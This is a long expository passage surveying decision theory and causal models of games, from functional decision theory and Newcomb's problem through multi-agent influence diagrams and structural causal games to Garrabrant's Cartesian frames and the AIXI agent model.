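Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the third option into *functional decision theory*. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), they compare it with the older evidential and causal decision theories. All three recommend the option with the highest expected payoff, but they calculate the probability of each outcome differently. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act like any other observation. Causal decision theory uses do(Act = a). Functional decision theory uses do(Output = a), where Output is a variable for what the agent's decision procedure returns. The last two use Pearl's operator in the same way, except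 that they apply it to different nodes.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind.

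In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the agent's act doesn't change the prediction, because the prediction is not an effect of the act. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box has an expected value of 1,000,000p. Taking both has an expected value of 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which equals 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever p is, so she should take both.

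If she intervenes on the output of her algorithm, both her act and the prediction change, because the predictor worked out what that algorithm would return. If the output is "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If it is "both boxes", that probability is 0.01, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

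| Node the agent sets | One box | Both boxes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | Both boxes |
| Algorithm's output | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |

With these amounts, setting the output favours taking one box even if the predictor is much less accurate than this, as long as it is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Conditioning on the act also gives 990,000 and 11,000, so evidential and functional decision theory agree in this problem. They disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning, as in the umbrella records. There, conditioning on the act favours leaving the umbrella at home, but intervening on either the act or the algorithm's output favours carrying it, because the weather doesn't depend on how the walker makes decisions.

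Yudkowsky and Soares give a clearer example. A homeowner has heard that she may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether she does, then sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so evidential decision theory favours paying. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If her algorithm returns "pay", she loses $1,000 whenever there are no termites, a loss she would avoid if it returned "refuse". Intervening on either her act or her algorithm's output therefore favours refusing.

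Defenders of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem argue that it rewards irrational people. Both sides agree that people who take one box usually end up richer, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes are filled. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, and they think a good theory shouldn't recommend abandoning itself. They also consider the problem fair, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides, but they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could punish everyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a functional decision theorist. This punishment also depends only on what people do, but a functional decision theorist could never escape it.

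Functional decision theory is harder to accept if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only after predicting that the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Causal and evidential decision theorists who see $1,000,000 take both boxes. A functional decision theorist takes one. She uses what she sees to identify which output to set, here the one for "the box is full", but doesn't update her probabilities on it. Assuming that she would take both boxes if the large one were empty, the output "one box" is worth $990,010 and "both boxes" is worth $11,000. In the version of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a complete strategy, as in a normal-form game, instead of a single action.

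### Playing against a copy

The choice of node matters even without a predictor. Suppose two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. This is a version of the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The first player's payoffs are these:

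| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Defect | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Defecting yields 1,000 more whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. An agent who intervenes on her act also holds the other player's choice fixed, so she defects. But the two players run the same algorithm and always choose alike, so an agent who intervenes on the algorithm's output changes both choices. She cooperates because she gets 1,000,000 if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect.

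According to *Decision theory*, an agent who intervenes on her physical make-up gives a different combination of answers. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has scanned her brain, because her make-up is then a cause of the prediction. But she defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in another room, because her make-up is not a cause of what the copy does.

| Node the agent sets | Newcomb's problem with a brain scan | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
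|---|---|---|
| Act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Physical make-up | One box | Defect |
| Algorithm's output | One box | Cooperate |

The players don't have to be certain that they are copies. Let r be the probability that the other player runs the same algorithm. Cooperating gains 1,000,000 if he does, while defecting always adds 1,000, so an agent who sets the algorithm's output should cooperate if r is greater than 0.001. This threshold doesn't depend on what an unrelated player would do. It is this low only because the payoff for mutual cooperation is a thousand times the payoff for mutual defection.

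Nash assumed that all players choose their strategies independently. This is a claim about how their decisions are related, and a payoff table doesn't show whether it is true. Checking it requires a causal diagram with a node for whatever the players have in common, and even then the answer depends on whether the deciding agent can set that node.

### Intervening on a mathematical fact

Functional decision theory requires the agent to imagine that her algorithm returns a different output from its actual one. But an algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If it returns "one box", it could not have returned "both boxes", just as 6,288 + 1,048 could not have equalled anything but 7,336. Pearl's interventions don't apply here, because they replace one mechanism with another and arithmetic has no mechanism to replace. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their proposal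 compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered defining a new operator that would make a mathematical statement true and work out what else would change, but found no clear way to do so. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a diagram of how other variables depend on the output of its decision function, and they apply Pearl's do operator to that diagram. This makes the calculations above possible, but it leaves open how the agent would get the diagram. Pearl's method for inferring a diagram from records needs variables that vary, and a fixed function always gives the same output on a fixed input. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

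Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would change if her algorithm returned something else, and that people already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them. They conclude that the problem is technical, not philosophical.

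The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because being uncertain about mathematics is different from supposing something one believes to be mathematically false. A mathematician exploring a conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, but an agent who follows functional decision theory may be almost certain that she will take one box and still have to work out what would happen if her algorithm returned "both boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no definition of probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements.

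The agent could instead ask what would happen if she used a different algorithm, since people can differ in how they decide, but this brings back the original problem. The predictor predicted the algorithm she actually uses, so to keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would have to imagine that predictors of that algorithm had expected it to behave like the new one.

It is also unclear when two systems run the same algorithm. In the comments under *Decision theory*, one reader compared the idea of an abstract computation behind several decisions to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. He suggested comparing the physical processes in two heads directly, as one would compare two similar plants without assuming an ideal plant that both resemble. Others saw no harm in the abstraction. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such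 objects exist. A modeller who draws one node for "the algorithm" must still decide which people, machines and predictions it affects, and that choice determines the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### One's own choice as evidence

An agent who intervenes on her act can also be unable to settle on a choice. In an old story, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be. Suppose he values survival at 1,000,000 and fleeing at −1,000. If he expects to stay, Death is probably waiting in Damascus, so he should flee. But if he expects to flee, he should stay. Causal decision theory gives him a reason to change his mind whatever he decides. If he instead intervenes on the output of his algorithm, he sees that he will die either way, so he stays and avoids losing 1,000.

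Pearl described a similar loop in 2013 and called it the paradox of inevitable regret. It involves exam results instead of a predictor. Researchers assign 200 students at random to two schools, A and B, with 100 at each. Half of the students at each school pass an exam at the end of the year. Another 200 students choose a school for themselves, 100 for each, and every one of them fails. (Perhaps each school neglects one of the two subjects in the exam, and students choose the school that lets them avoid their weaker subject.)

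Joe is about to choose A. Everyone who chose A failed, so he can expect to fail there, but he would pass at B. About half of the students assigned to B would have chosen it anyway, and they must have failed, like everyone else who chose B. Since half of all the students assigned to B passed, those who passed must be the students who would have chosen A. The same calculation gave the value of leaving the umbrella at home for people who had carried one.

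Joe therefore decides to go to B. But now he is a student who chooses B, and by the same argument he would pass at A. If he changes his mind again, he is back where he started. He might as well toss a coin, which would give him the same 50 per cent chance of passing as students assigned at random. Pearl notes that game theorists randomize for a different reason. A mixed strategy protects a player against an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice, while the exam results here follow a fixed pattern that doesn't respond to Joe.

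The loop depends on treating each new decision as the kind of choice the researchers recorded. In Dawid's terms, the data link the results to what students intended before anyone interfered, and it is unclear whether Joe's second thoughts count as a new intention. Pearl answers that students who reason from the data are no longer comparable to the students who produced them. A student who ignores the data remains comparable and can expect to fail, but he has no dilemma. Pearl concludes that Joe should switch to B if he was simply about to choose A. If he has followed the whole argument and seen that each choice undermines itself, he cannot use the data to decide, because the students in the study chose without knowing the results.

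## Games drawn as causal graphs, 2003–2025

Howard and Matheson's influence diagrams have a single decision-maker, so anyone else's behaviour has to be represented as a chance node with known probabilities. This works for the weather, but not for a person who adjusts to what the decision-maker is likely to do. The computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch therefore let several agents own nodes in the same diagram. They presented the idea at a symposium in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) and then published it as a journal article (2003), in which they argue that game trees and payoff tables obscure much of the structure of real games.

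A *multi-agent influence diagram* has the same chance, decision and utility nodes as an ordinary influence diagram, but each decision and utility node belongs to one of several agents. The arrows into a decision still show what the agent making it knows when choosing. An agent's payoff is the sum of her utility variables.

Suppose an umbrella seller can see the weather and the walker cannot. The seller announces "rain" or "sun", truthfully or not, and the walker hears the announcement and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Her payoffs are the same as before. The seller earns 1 if the walker carries an umbrella and 0 otherwise. The diagram has arrows from the weather to the announcement, from the announcement to the umbrella, from the weather and the umbrella to the walker's payoff, and from the umbrella to the seller's payoff. No arrow runs from the weather to the umbrella, because the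 walker cannot see the weather.

A strategy gives the probability of each option for every combination of values the agent might see. A chance variable's probabilities have the same form, so once every agent has a strategy, one can treat the decisions as chance variables, and the diagram becomes one of the networks Pearl described in 1988. Koller and Milch needed only his theory of probabilities, so the arrows between chance variables don't have to be causal.

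### Whose strategy matters to whom

To choose well, an agent often has to know how somebody else will choose. In Koller and Milch's terms, decision D *strategically relies* on decision D′ if changing only the strategy at D′ can turn an optimal strategy at D into one that is no longer optimal. They give a test for this that uses only the diagram:

1. Add an extra parent to D′, standing for the choice of strategy there.
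2. Treat D and its parents as known.
3. Look for an unblocked path, in the sense of d-separation, from the extra parent to a utility variable that belongs to D's owner and lies further along the arrows from D. If there is none, D does not rely on D′.

For the walker's decision, the extra parent points to the announcement, which is a collider between that parent and the weather. She knows the announcement, so the path through the weather to her payoff is unblocked. She therefore cannot infer the weather from an announcement of "rain" unless she knows in what weather the seller makes it. If she looks out of the window, she knows the weather, which blocks the path, so the seller's strategy no longer matters to her. The seller relies on the walker's strategy in both cases, because her strategy determines whether an announcement leads to a sale.

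The test detects every case of reliance. It can also flag two decisions that happen not to affect each other in a particular game, but only if they do in some other game with the same diagram. Pearl's stability assumption dealt with the same kind of coincidence.

Koller and Milch used the test to break games into smaller ones. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to build a patio and whether to poison her neighbour Bob's tree, which blocks the view. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not why, and can call a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor comes before deciding about the patio. Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, since a sick tree needs the same care whatever made it sick. Alice's patio decision relies on Bob's strategy, which affects what she can infer about the tree from a doctor's visit. Her poisoning decision relies on both of the others. One can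 therefore find Bob's best strategy first, then Alice's for the patio, and finally her best choice about the poison. Game theorists had long worked backwards like this in games where everyone sees every move, but in this game Bob can't see whether Alice poisoned the tree.

Decisions that rely on each other, as the seller's and the walker's do, have to be solved together. Koller and Milch tested their method on landowners along a new road, each of whom chooses what to build and cares what the neighbours build. With only four owners and three kinds of building, the payoff table would have more than 10²⁷ cells. Only owners directly across the road from each other rely on one another, so the program could solve one pair at a time, and it handled 34 owners in under an hour and a half.

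Game trees are sometimes a better choice than causal diagrams. In the centipede game, player 1 may stop before player 2 has anything to decide. That branch of the tree ends there, but the basic causal diagram still includes player 2's decision.

Diagrams can also reveal more self-contained parts of a game than trees do, which makes Selten's subgame perfection a stronger requirement. Hammond, Fox and colleagues began to develop this idea in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game sees the weather before making an offer, although nobody's payoff depends on it. The responder sees the offer but not the weather, so each of her information sets now contains a point after rain and a point after sun. The tree then has no self-contained part smaller than the whole, so subgame perfection no longer excludes her threat to reject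 a low offer. In the diagram, her decision still doesn't rely on the proposer's, so one can consider it separately and rule out the threat.

### Settable systems

In *Settable Systems* (2009), the economists Halbert White and Karim Chalak argue that Pearl's causal models had little influence on economics partly because they handle optimization and equilibrium badly. The models have this difficulty because their equations must have exactly one solution.

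Their example is a program that fits a line y = α + βx to data by choosing the intercept α and slope β that minimize the average squared error. The program can also choose either number with the other held fixed. Suppose x is 2 in every record and y averages 10. The best intercept for a given slope is then 10 − 2β, and the best slope for a given intercept is 5 − α/2. These are two ways of writing the same equation, so infinitely many pairs solve both, including (10, 0) and (0, 5). Pearl's definition therefore doesn't apply, even though it is clear how the best intercept changes with the slope.

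White and Chalak give each variable two roles. Its *setting* is a value imposed from outside, and its *response* is the value it takes when free to adjust. The equations above then give the intercept's response to the slope's setting, and the slope's response to the intercept's setting. Settings and responses don't have to agree, so the equations no longer need a common solution. The distinction also makes sense of the two people who each go to whichever concert the other attends, since each person's response is the concert the other is set to attend.

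The modeller also has to partition the variables into groups that adjust together, and what causes what depends on this choice. If the intercept and slope are in separate groups, each is a cause of the other, but if they are in the same group, the program chooses both at once and only the data affect them.

Each response must still be a single value, so when several are equally good, White and Chalak add a rule for choosing one, such as taking the simplest. Here that rule gives a slope of 0 and an intercept of 10. A settable system for a game with several equilibria must therefore include a procedure for selecting one, which economists often don't have.

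### Strategies as variables

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, instead keep all the equilibria. They name Pearl's causal models and Koller and Milch's diagrams as the two things they are combining, and both appear intact in the definitions. A *structural causal game* consists of:

- a set of agents;
- chance, decision and utility variables in a directed acyclic graph, with each decision and utility variable assigned to an agent;
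- an independent background factor with given probabilities for each variable;
- a function for each chance and utility variable, which sets its value from its parents and its background factor.

A decision variable has no function until an agent chooses one. Any choice of functions must produce a structural causal model, so the arrows now have to represent causes. A version without background factors, called a *causal game*, is enough to answer questions about interventions.

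Hammond and colleagues then add a *mechanism variable* for each variable in the game and draw an arrow from the mechanism variable to the original one. The mechanism variable for the weather sets the probability of rain at 0.3. The one for the announcement is the seller's strategy, and the one for the umbrella is the walker's. Pearl's extra parent F could only leave a variable alone or force a value on it, whereas a mechanism variable can take any complete rule for its variable as its value. Dawid drew similar diagrams in 2002, but without arrows between the mechanisms.

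Those arrows are the main addition. The walker's strategy depends on the probability of rain, her payoffs and the seller's strategy, which in turn depends on hers. The two strategies therefore form a loop, even though the weather, the announcement and the umbrella do not.

A structural causal game doesn't determine what anyone will do. The walker's payoff function specifies how much she values each outcome, but the definition doesn't make her pursue a high value. The modeller has to add a *rationality relation* for each decision, which lists the acceptable strategies for every combination of the mechanisms it depends on. The usual relation accepts every best response. Others could accept any strategy within a small margin of the best, or require the agent to choose at random. It must be a relation rather than a function because an agent may have several equally good strategies. A *rational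 outcome* is a combination of strategies, each acceptable given the rest. If each agent has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

The relation is needed to predict the effect of a change to the rules. Pearl's interventions leave all the other mechanisms unchanged, but if someone doubles the price of umbrellas, people's strategies for buying them will change too. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of intervention. One made *after* the agents have chosen their strategies acts on an ordinary variable and leaves the strategies as they were. If the intervention is made *before* they choose, it acts on a mechanism variable, and any strategy that depends on that variable can adjust. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose, so a secret change made a year in advance counts as one made afterwards.

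### Forcing the seller to be truthful

In the game between the seller and the walker, the walker should carry an umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. If the seller always says the same thing, the walker learns nothing from the announcement, so the probability stays at 0.3 and she carries an umbrella.

In one equilibrium, the seller always says "rain", and the walker ignores him and always carries the umbrella. Her expected payoff is 7.4, and he earns 1 every day. If an inspector secretly replaces his announcements with truthful ones, the walker still ignores them, so her payoff remains 7.4. If the inspector instead imposes truthfulness before the players choose their strategies, and tells the walker, her only best response is to carry the umbrella after "rain" and leave it behind after "sun". Her payoff rises to 8.8, the same as if she could see the weather herself.

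In another equilibrium, the walker follows the announcement, and the seller says "rain" every day because this makes her buy. She has no reason to change her strategy, because she never hears "sun" and carrying the umbrella is her best choice when the seller says "rain" whatever the weather. She again gets 7.4. But if the inspector secretly makes the announcements truthful, she leaves the umbrella at home on sunny days and gets 8.8.

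In one equilibrium, the seller always says "sun", and she carries an umbrella after "sun" but leaves it after "rain". Secretly making him truthful then leads her to carry an umbrella only in the sun, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

| Walker's strategy in equilibrium | No intervention | Truth imposed after strategies are chosen | Truth imposed before, walker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
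| Carry only after "rain" | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Carry only after "sun" | 7.4 | 5.6 | 8.8 |

In both of the first two equilibria, the seller says "rain" and the walker carries an umbrella every day. They differ only in what the walker would do on hearing "sun", which never happens, so no amount of data from the undisturbed game could show which answer in the third column is right. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out either one, because the only subgame is the whole game.

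A causal question about a game therefore generally has a set of answers, one for each rational outcome. If the walker may also randomize after the announcement she never hears, the answers in the third column take every value from 5.6 to 8.8. One can still ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. For example, the walker is always at least as well off if she is told about the inspector, because 8.8 is the top of the range.

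Hammond and colleagues illustrate the same points with a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting the job adds 5 to either type's payoff, while getting a degree subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm wants hard workers but sees only whether an applicant has a degree. In some equilibria, neither type goes to university and the firm hires both. Since the firm never sees a graduate in these equilibria, it may plan to hire graduates with any probability q. If an intervention sends the worker to university and the firm doesn't change its strategy, the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 1.5, which ranges from −1.5 to 3.5 depending on q.

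Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this before it chooses its strategy. A degree then gives the firm no information about the worker, so the firm hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. Workers do not choose by lottery in any equilibrium of the original game, so the lottery cannot be treated as an observation from that game, but one can still work out what would happen if somebody imposed it.

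Counterfactuals need a further convention because, as in the umbrella records, the probabilities alone don't determine the function behind them. Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent randomizes independently in each situation she might face. Someone in the records who carried an umbrella in rain would therefore have carried one in sun with probability 0.2, the usual probability in sun. This is a reasonable default when we know nothing about how people randomize.

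### Four basic operations

An intervention can also be visible to some agents and hidden from others. If the inspector tells one of two walkers, for example, the first can get 8.8 while the second goes on ignoring the announcements and gets 7.4. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They build every intervention from four operations, here applied to the seller:

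- *Fix an ordinary variable.* The inspector replaces the announcements, and the strategies stay the same.
- *Fix a mechanism variable.* The inspector imposes a truthful strategy, and the walker can respond to it.
- *Add a variable.* A new law fines the seller 2 for each false announcement, which adds a utility variable with arrows from the weather and the announcement.
- *Remove a variable.* The law bans announcements altogether.

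The seller can still lie despite the fine, but a false announcement could earn him at most 1, so he will tell the truth whatever the walker does, and she will do best to follow what he says. She gets 8.8, and his expected earnings fall from 1 to 0.3.

Mishra and colleagues prove that these operations are sound and complete, meaning that each is a valid intervention and that every intervention is some combination of them. They define an intervention as any change from one set of joint distributions to another, with one distribution for each rational outcome. This broad definition makes the result less surprising. They include the first operation only for convenience, since removing a variable and adding a replacement has the same effect.

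They also use the theory to study commitment, in which an agent gains by fixing her strategy before the others choose. Newcomb's problem can be written this way, with the predictor as a second player who wants to be right. If the agent plays a best response, she holds the predictor's strategy fixed and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. If someone imposes "take one box" on her and the predictor knows it, she gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist compares her options with the predictor's strategy held fixed, while a functional decision theorist lets the prediction change with her choice. Choosing a rationality relation therefore also means choosing between decision theories.

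### Causes and the power to prevent

A game model can also omit payoffs and describe what groups of agents can do. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) translates a structural causal model into a *concurrent game structure*, a set of states with rules for how the agents' simultaneous actions lead from one state to the next. The modeller marks some variables as agents. Each agent's actions are the possible values of its variable, and choosing an action amounts to intervening on that variable. Agents whose variables come earlier in the causal order move first.

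Their example is a car with an obstacle in its path. A detection system signals the obstacle to a driving assistant, which brakes. The human driver is distracted and would have driven on. Under a definition by Joseph Halpern and Pearl, the signal and the braking are each a cause of the car not colliding. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred had the event been different, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. When several variables form a cause together, none may be superfluous.

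The main result of Kerkhove and colleagues is that a group's actions caused an outcome in this sense if and only if the group had a strategy that would have led to the opposite outcome, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. Pauly's effectivity functions instead describe what a group can force whatever the others do. Given that the driver was distracted, the driving assistant could have brought about a collision by not braking, but it could not have forced one in Pauly's sense, because the driver was able to brake.

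### Using one's instincts

In a structural causal game, a decision variable has no mechanism until an agent chooses one. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Rationality*, instead start from people who already have a mechanism, namely their instincts. These may respond to circumstances that the people cannot identify, as when the behaviour of a police officer affects a suspect without the suspect noticing. Each player then has three kinds of action:

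- follow the instinct;
- ignore it and take a fixed action, as in an ordinary game;
- notice the instinct and make the action depend on it, for example by doing the opposite.

The umbrella records illustrate the difference if the people in them have forgotten the forecast and only feel inclined to carry an umbrella or not. Following this inclination gives 8.34, the same as following the forecast and more than always or never carrying an umbrella. Doing the opposite gives only 6.06, so they should follow their inclination.

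In a game, whether to do so can depend on facts that the ordinary payoff table doesn't contain. Maiti and colleagues describe two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which hidden circumstances affect how the prisoners' choices turn out. In one version their instincts read these circumstances correctly, and in the other they get them backwards. If the prisoners ignore their instincts, both versions have the same payoff table, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Each prisoner's expected payoff is as follows:

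| | Good instincts | Bad instincts |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow their instincts | 0 | −2.4 |
| Both defect | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Both do the opposite | −2.4 | 0 |

When the prisoners' instincts are bad, doing the opposite is also an equilibrium, because neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Maiti and colleagues call players *counterfactually rational* if each chooses both the kind of action and the action itself to maximize their expected payoff, given that the others do the same.

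Having more kinds of action available can also hurt a player. In another of their games, if player 1 can only take fixed actions, player 2 does best to follow his instinct, and both get 0. If player 1 can also do the opposite of her instinct, doing so is better for her whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then protects himself by ignoring his own instinct, and both get −1. Player 1 would be better off without the extra option, but only if player 2 could see that she didn't have it.

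One could object that an instinct is just another observation, and that adding an arrow from it to the decision would give an ordinary game in which "do the opposite" is one of four strategies. Maiti and colleagues accept that their games can be written as larger payoff tables, but reply that one needs the causal model to calculate the entries and that a table doesn't show whether a player can carry out a given strategy. The first point is convincing, since the two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma look the same until one knows how the instincts work, but the second applies to any payoff table.

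The proposal also depends on what counts as an instinct. Maiti and colleagues avoid endless changes of mind, like those of Pearl's student Joe, by counting only the last choice a person makes before acting. This makes the instinct well defined, but someone who has reasoned from the data may still not be comparable to the people in it.

### What the modeller still assumes

These frameworks take the agents as given and derive strategic reliance, rational outcomes and the answers to causal questions. In a structural causal game, the modeller decides which variables are decisions, which agent makes each one, and which variables record an agent's utility. In the car example, the detection system counts as an agent although it only reports whether there is an obstacle. Maiti and colleagues likewise begin with a list of agents and the action variables each controls.

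With mechanism variables, a modeller can work out how a strategy would change if the payoffs changed, which cannot be done with an ordinary causal model of behaviour. Later researchers turned this question into an experimental test for finding agents. In a causal game, however, the answer follows from the rationality relation, which the modeller also assumes.

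## Cartesian frames and agents defined by their options, 2020–2021

Anyone who draws a causal game has to decide beforehand who the agents are and which variables each of them sets. Scott Garrabrant wanted to derive more of this. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he describes his plan as applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Marcus Hutter's. (Hutter is a computer scientist who had proposed a mathematical model of an ideal agent.) Garrabrant compares what theorists start from in each field with what they derive:

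| Field | What theorists start from | What they derive |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | The table of a game (normal form) | Its tree of moves (extensive form) |
| Pearl's causal models | The joint distribution of some variables | A diagram of causes |
| Garrabrant's theory of agents | A Cartesian frame | What an agent controls and observes, which agents it contains, and an order in time |

Garrabrant says that the game analogy is more relevant formally, while the Pearl analogy better explains why he is interested in the derivation. Accordingly, his definitions reuse the game theorists' table, with possible worlds in place of payoffs, but none of Pearl's mathematics. He took from Pearl the aim of finding something like time and causation in the structure of a static object.

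### Hutter's agent

In Hutter's model, an agent outputs an action at each step and its environment returns an input, which the agent can use to choose its next action. In the best-known version, called AIXI, the input includes a reward. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real machine could do this, because it would need unlimited computing power.

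The model assumes actions, observations, time steps and a fixed boundary between the agent and everything else. Garrabrant and Abram Demski had already objected in "Embedded Agency" that AIXI is separate from its environment, as Descartes thought the soul was from the body, whereas real agents are part of the world they act on. The model also can't represent an agent that is part of another agent. And the modeller has to decide exactly what counts as an output, such as whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words.

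Garrabrant kept the division between agent and environment but treated it as a "frame", one of many ways to divide up the same set of possible worlds, rather than as a basic feature of the world. He hoped that treating inputs, outputs and time as derived notions would make them depend less on exactly where the modeller draws the boundary.

### Options, environments and worlds

A *Cartesian frame* over a set W of possible worlds consists of two sets, A and E, and a function that assigns a world a · e in W to each a in A and e in E. One can write it as a table with a row for each member of A, a column for each member of E, and a world in each cell.

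The members of A are the agent's options. An option can be anything the agent could choose to be, including a complete plan for a year, so Garrabrant avoids calling options actions. The members of E are the possible environments. Each environment determines which world results from each option, so E can represent the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior".

A property of the world, such as "it is raining", is the set of worlds in which it holds. Garrabrant defines four relations between an agent and a set of worlds S:

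- S is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S. In symbols, there is an a in A such that a · e ∈ S for every e in E.
- S is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, there is an option a that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. That is, for every e in E, if a · e ∈ S then a · e = a₀ · e, and if a · e ∉ S then a · e = a₁ · e.

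Cartesian frames use controllable sets in place of outputs and observable sets in place of inputs. An agent observes whether it rains when, for any two things she could do, she could also do one if it rains and the other if it doesn't. Observing is therefore a property of her options, not an event such as checking a forecast.

Both notions are broader than the ones they replace. An agent who can ensure something can also ensure everything that follows from it. For example, if moving her mouth in a certain way guarantees that the words come out, a speaker who can ensure the movement can also ensure the words. An agent who can observe S and T can also observe "not S", "S and T" and "S or T".

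### Three walkers

Garrabrant illustrates the definitions with three versions of the umbrella case. In the table below, u and n mean umbrella and no umbrella, r and s mean rain and sun, and m means a world where a meteor strikes before the walker is born.

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | ur | us | m |
| Never carry | nr | ns | m |
| Carry only in rain | ur | ns | m |
| Carry only in sun | nr | us | m |

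This is the frame of a walker who can see the weather but might never be born. Deleting the meteor column gives a walker who can see the weather and faces no such risk. Deleting the last two rows as well gives a walker who cannot see the weather. The definitions give these results:

| | Weather unseen | Weather seen | Weather seen, meteor possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ensurable sets | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | {ur, us, m}, {nr, ns, m}, {ur, ns, m}, {nr, us, m} |
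| Controllable sets | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | None |
| Observable sets | Only the empty set and W | Also {ur, nr} and {us, ns} | Every combination of {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and {m} |

A walker who cannot see the weather controls only whether she carries an umbrella. If she can see it, she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather, and she can observe whether it is raining, represented by the set {ur, nr} (umbrella with rain, no umbrella with rain).

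If a meteor is possible, the walker controls nothing, because she can't ensure any set that leaves out m or prevent any set that contains it. Garrabrant suggests two ways around this. One is to count ensurable sets as outputs, since she can still ensure that she carries an umbrella if there is no meteor. The other is to *assume* that there is no meteor, which means deleting its column. The walker can also "observe" the meteor, although she doesn't exist in the world where it strikes. All her options have the same result there, so she trivially has every option that depends on whether it strikes.

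Two extreme cases are just as odd. A bystander with a single option, facing an environment that determines both the weather and the umbrella, controls nothing and observes everything. An agent who determines both herself, with only one possible environment, controls 14 of the 16 sets of worlds but observes only the empty set and W. The bystander meets the definition of observing trivially because she has no choices to vary, while the all-powerful agent could falsify any fact she was trying to condition on.

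We can also test for observability by splitting a frame into smaller frames and recombining them. We assume rain in one and sun in the other, and in each the walker has two options, "umbrella" and "no umbrella". To recombine them, we let the environment choose the weather and give her every pair of options, one for rain and one for sun. This produces four rows, as in the frame of the walker who can see the weather. The weather is observable exactly when this procedure returns the original frame. A walker who cannot see the weather starts with two rows and ends with four, so the weather is not observable to her.

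### Why an agent cannot control what it observes

Garrabrant proved that if E is not empty, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable. He first showed that if a set S is observable, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

Suppose instead that some column e contains a world inside S and another outside it. Then there are options a₀ and a₁ such that a₀ · e is in S and a₁ · e is not. Since S is observable, the agent must also have an option a that copies a₁ inside S and a₀ outside it. If a · e is in S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so there can be no such column. (For the umbrella, this would be the plan "carry it if and only if I am not carrying it".)

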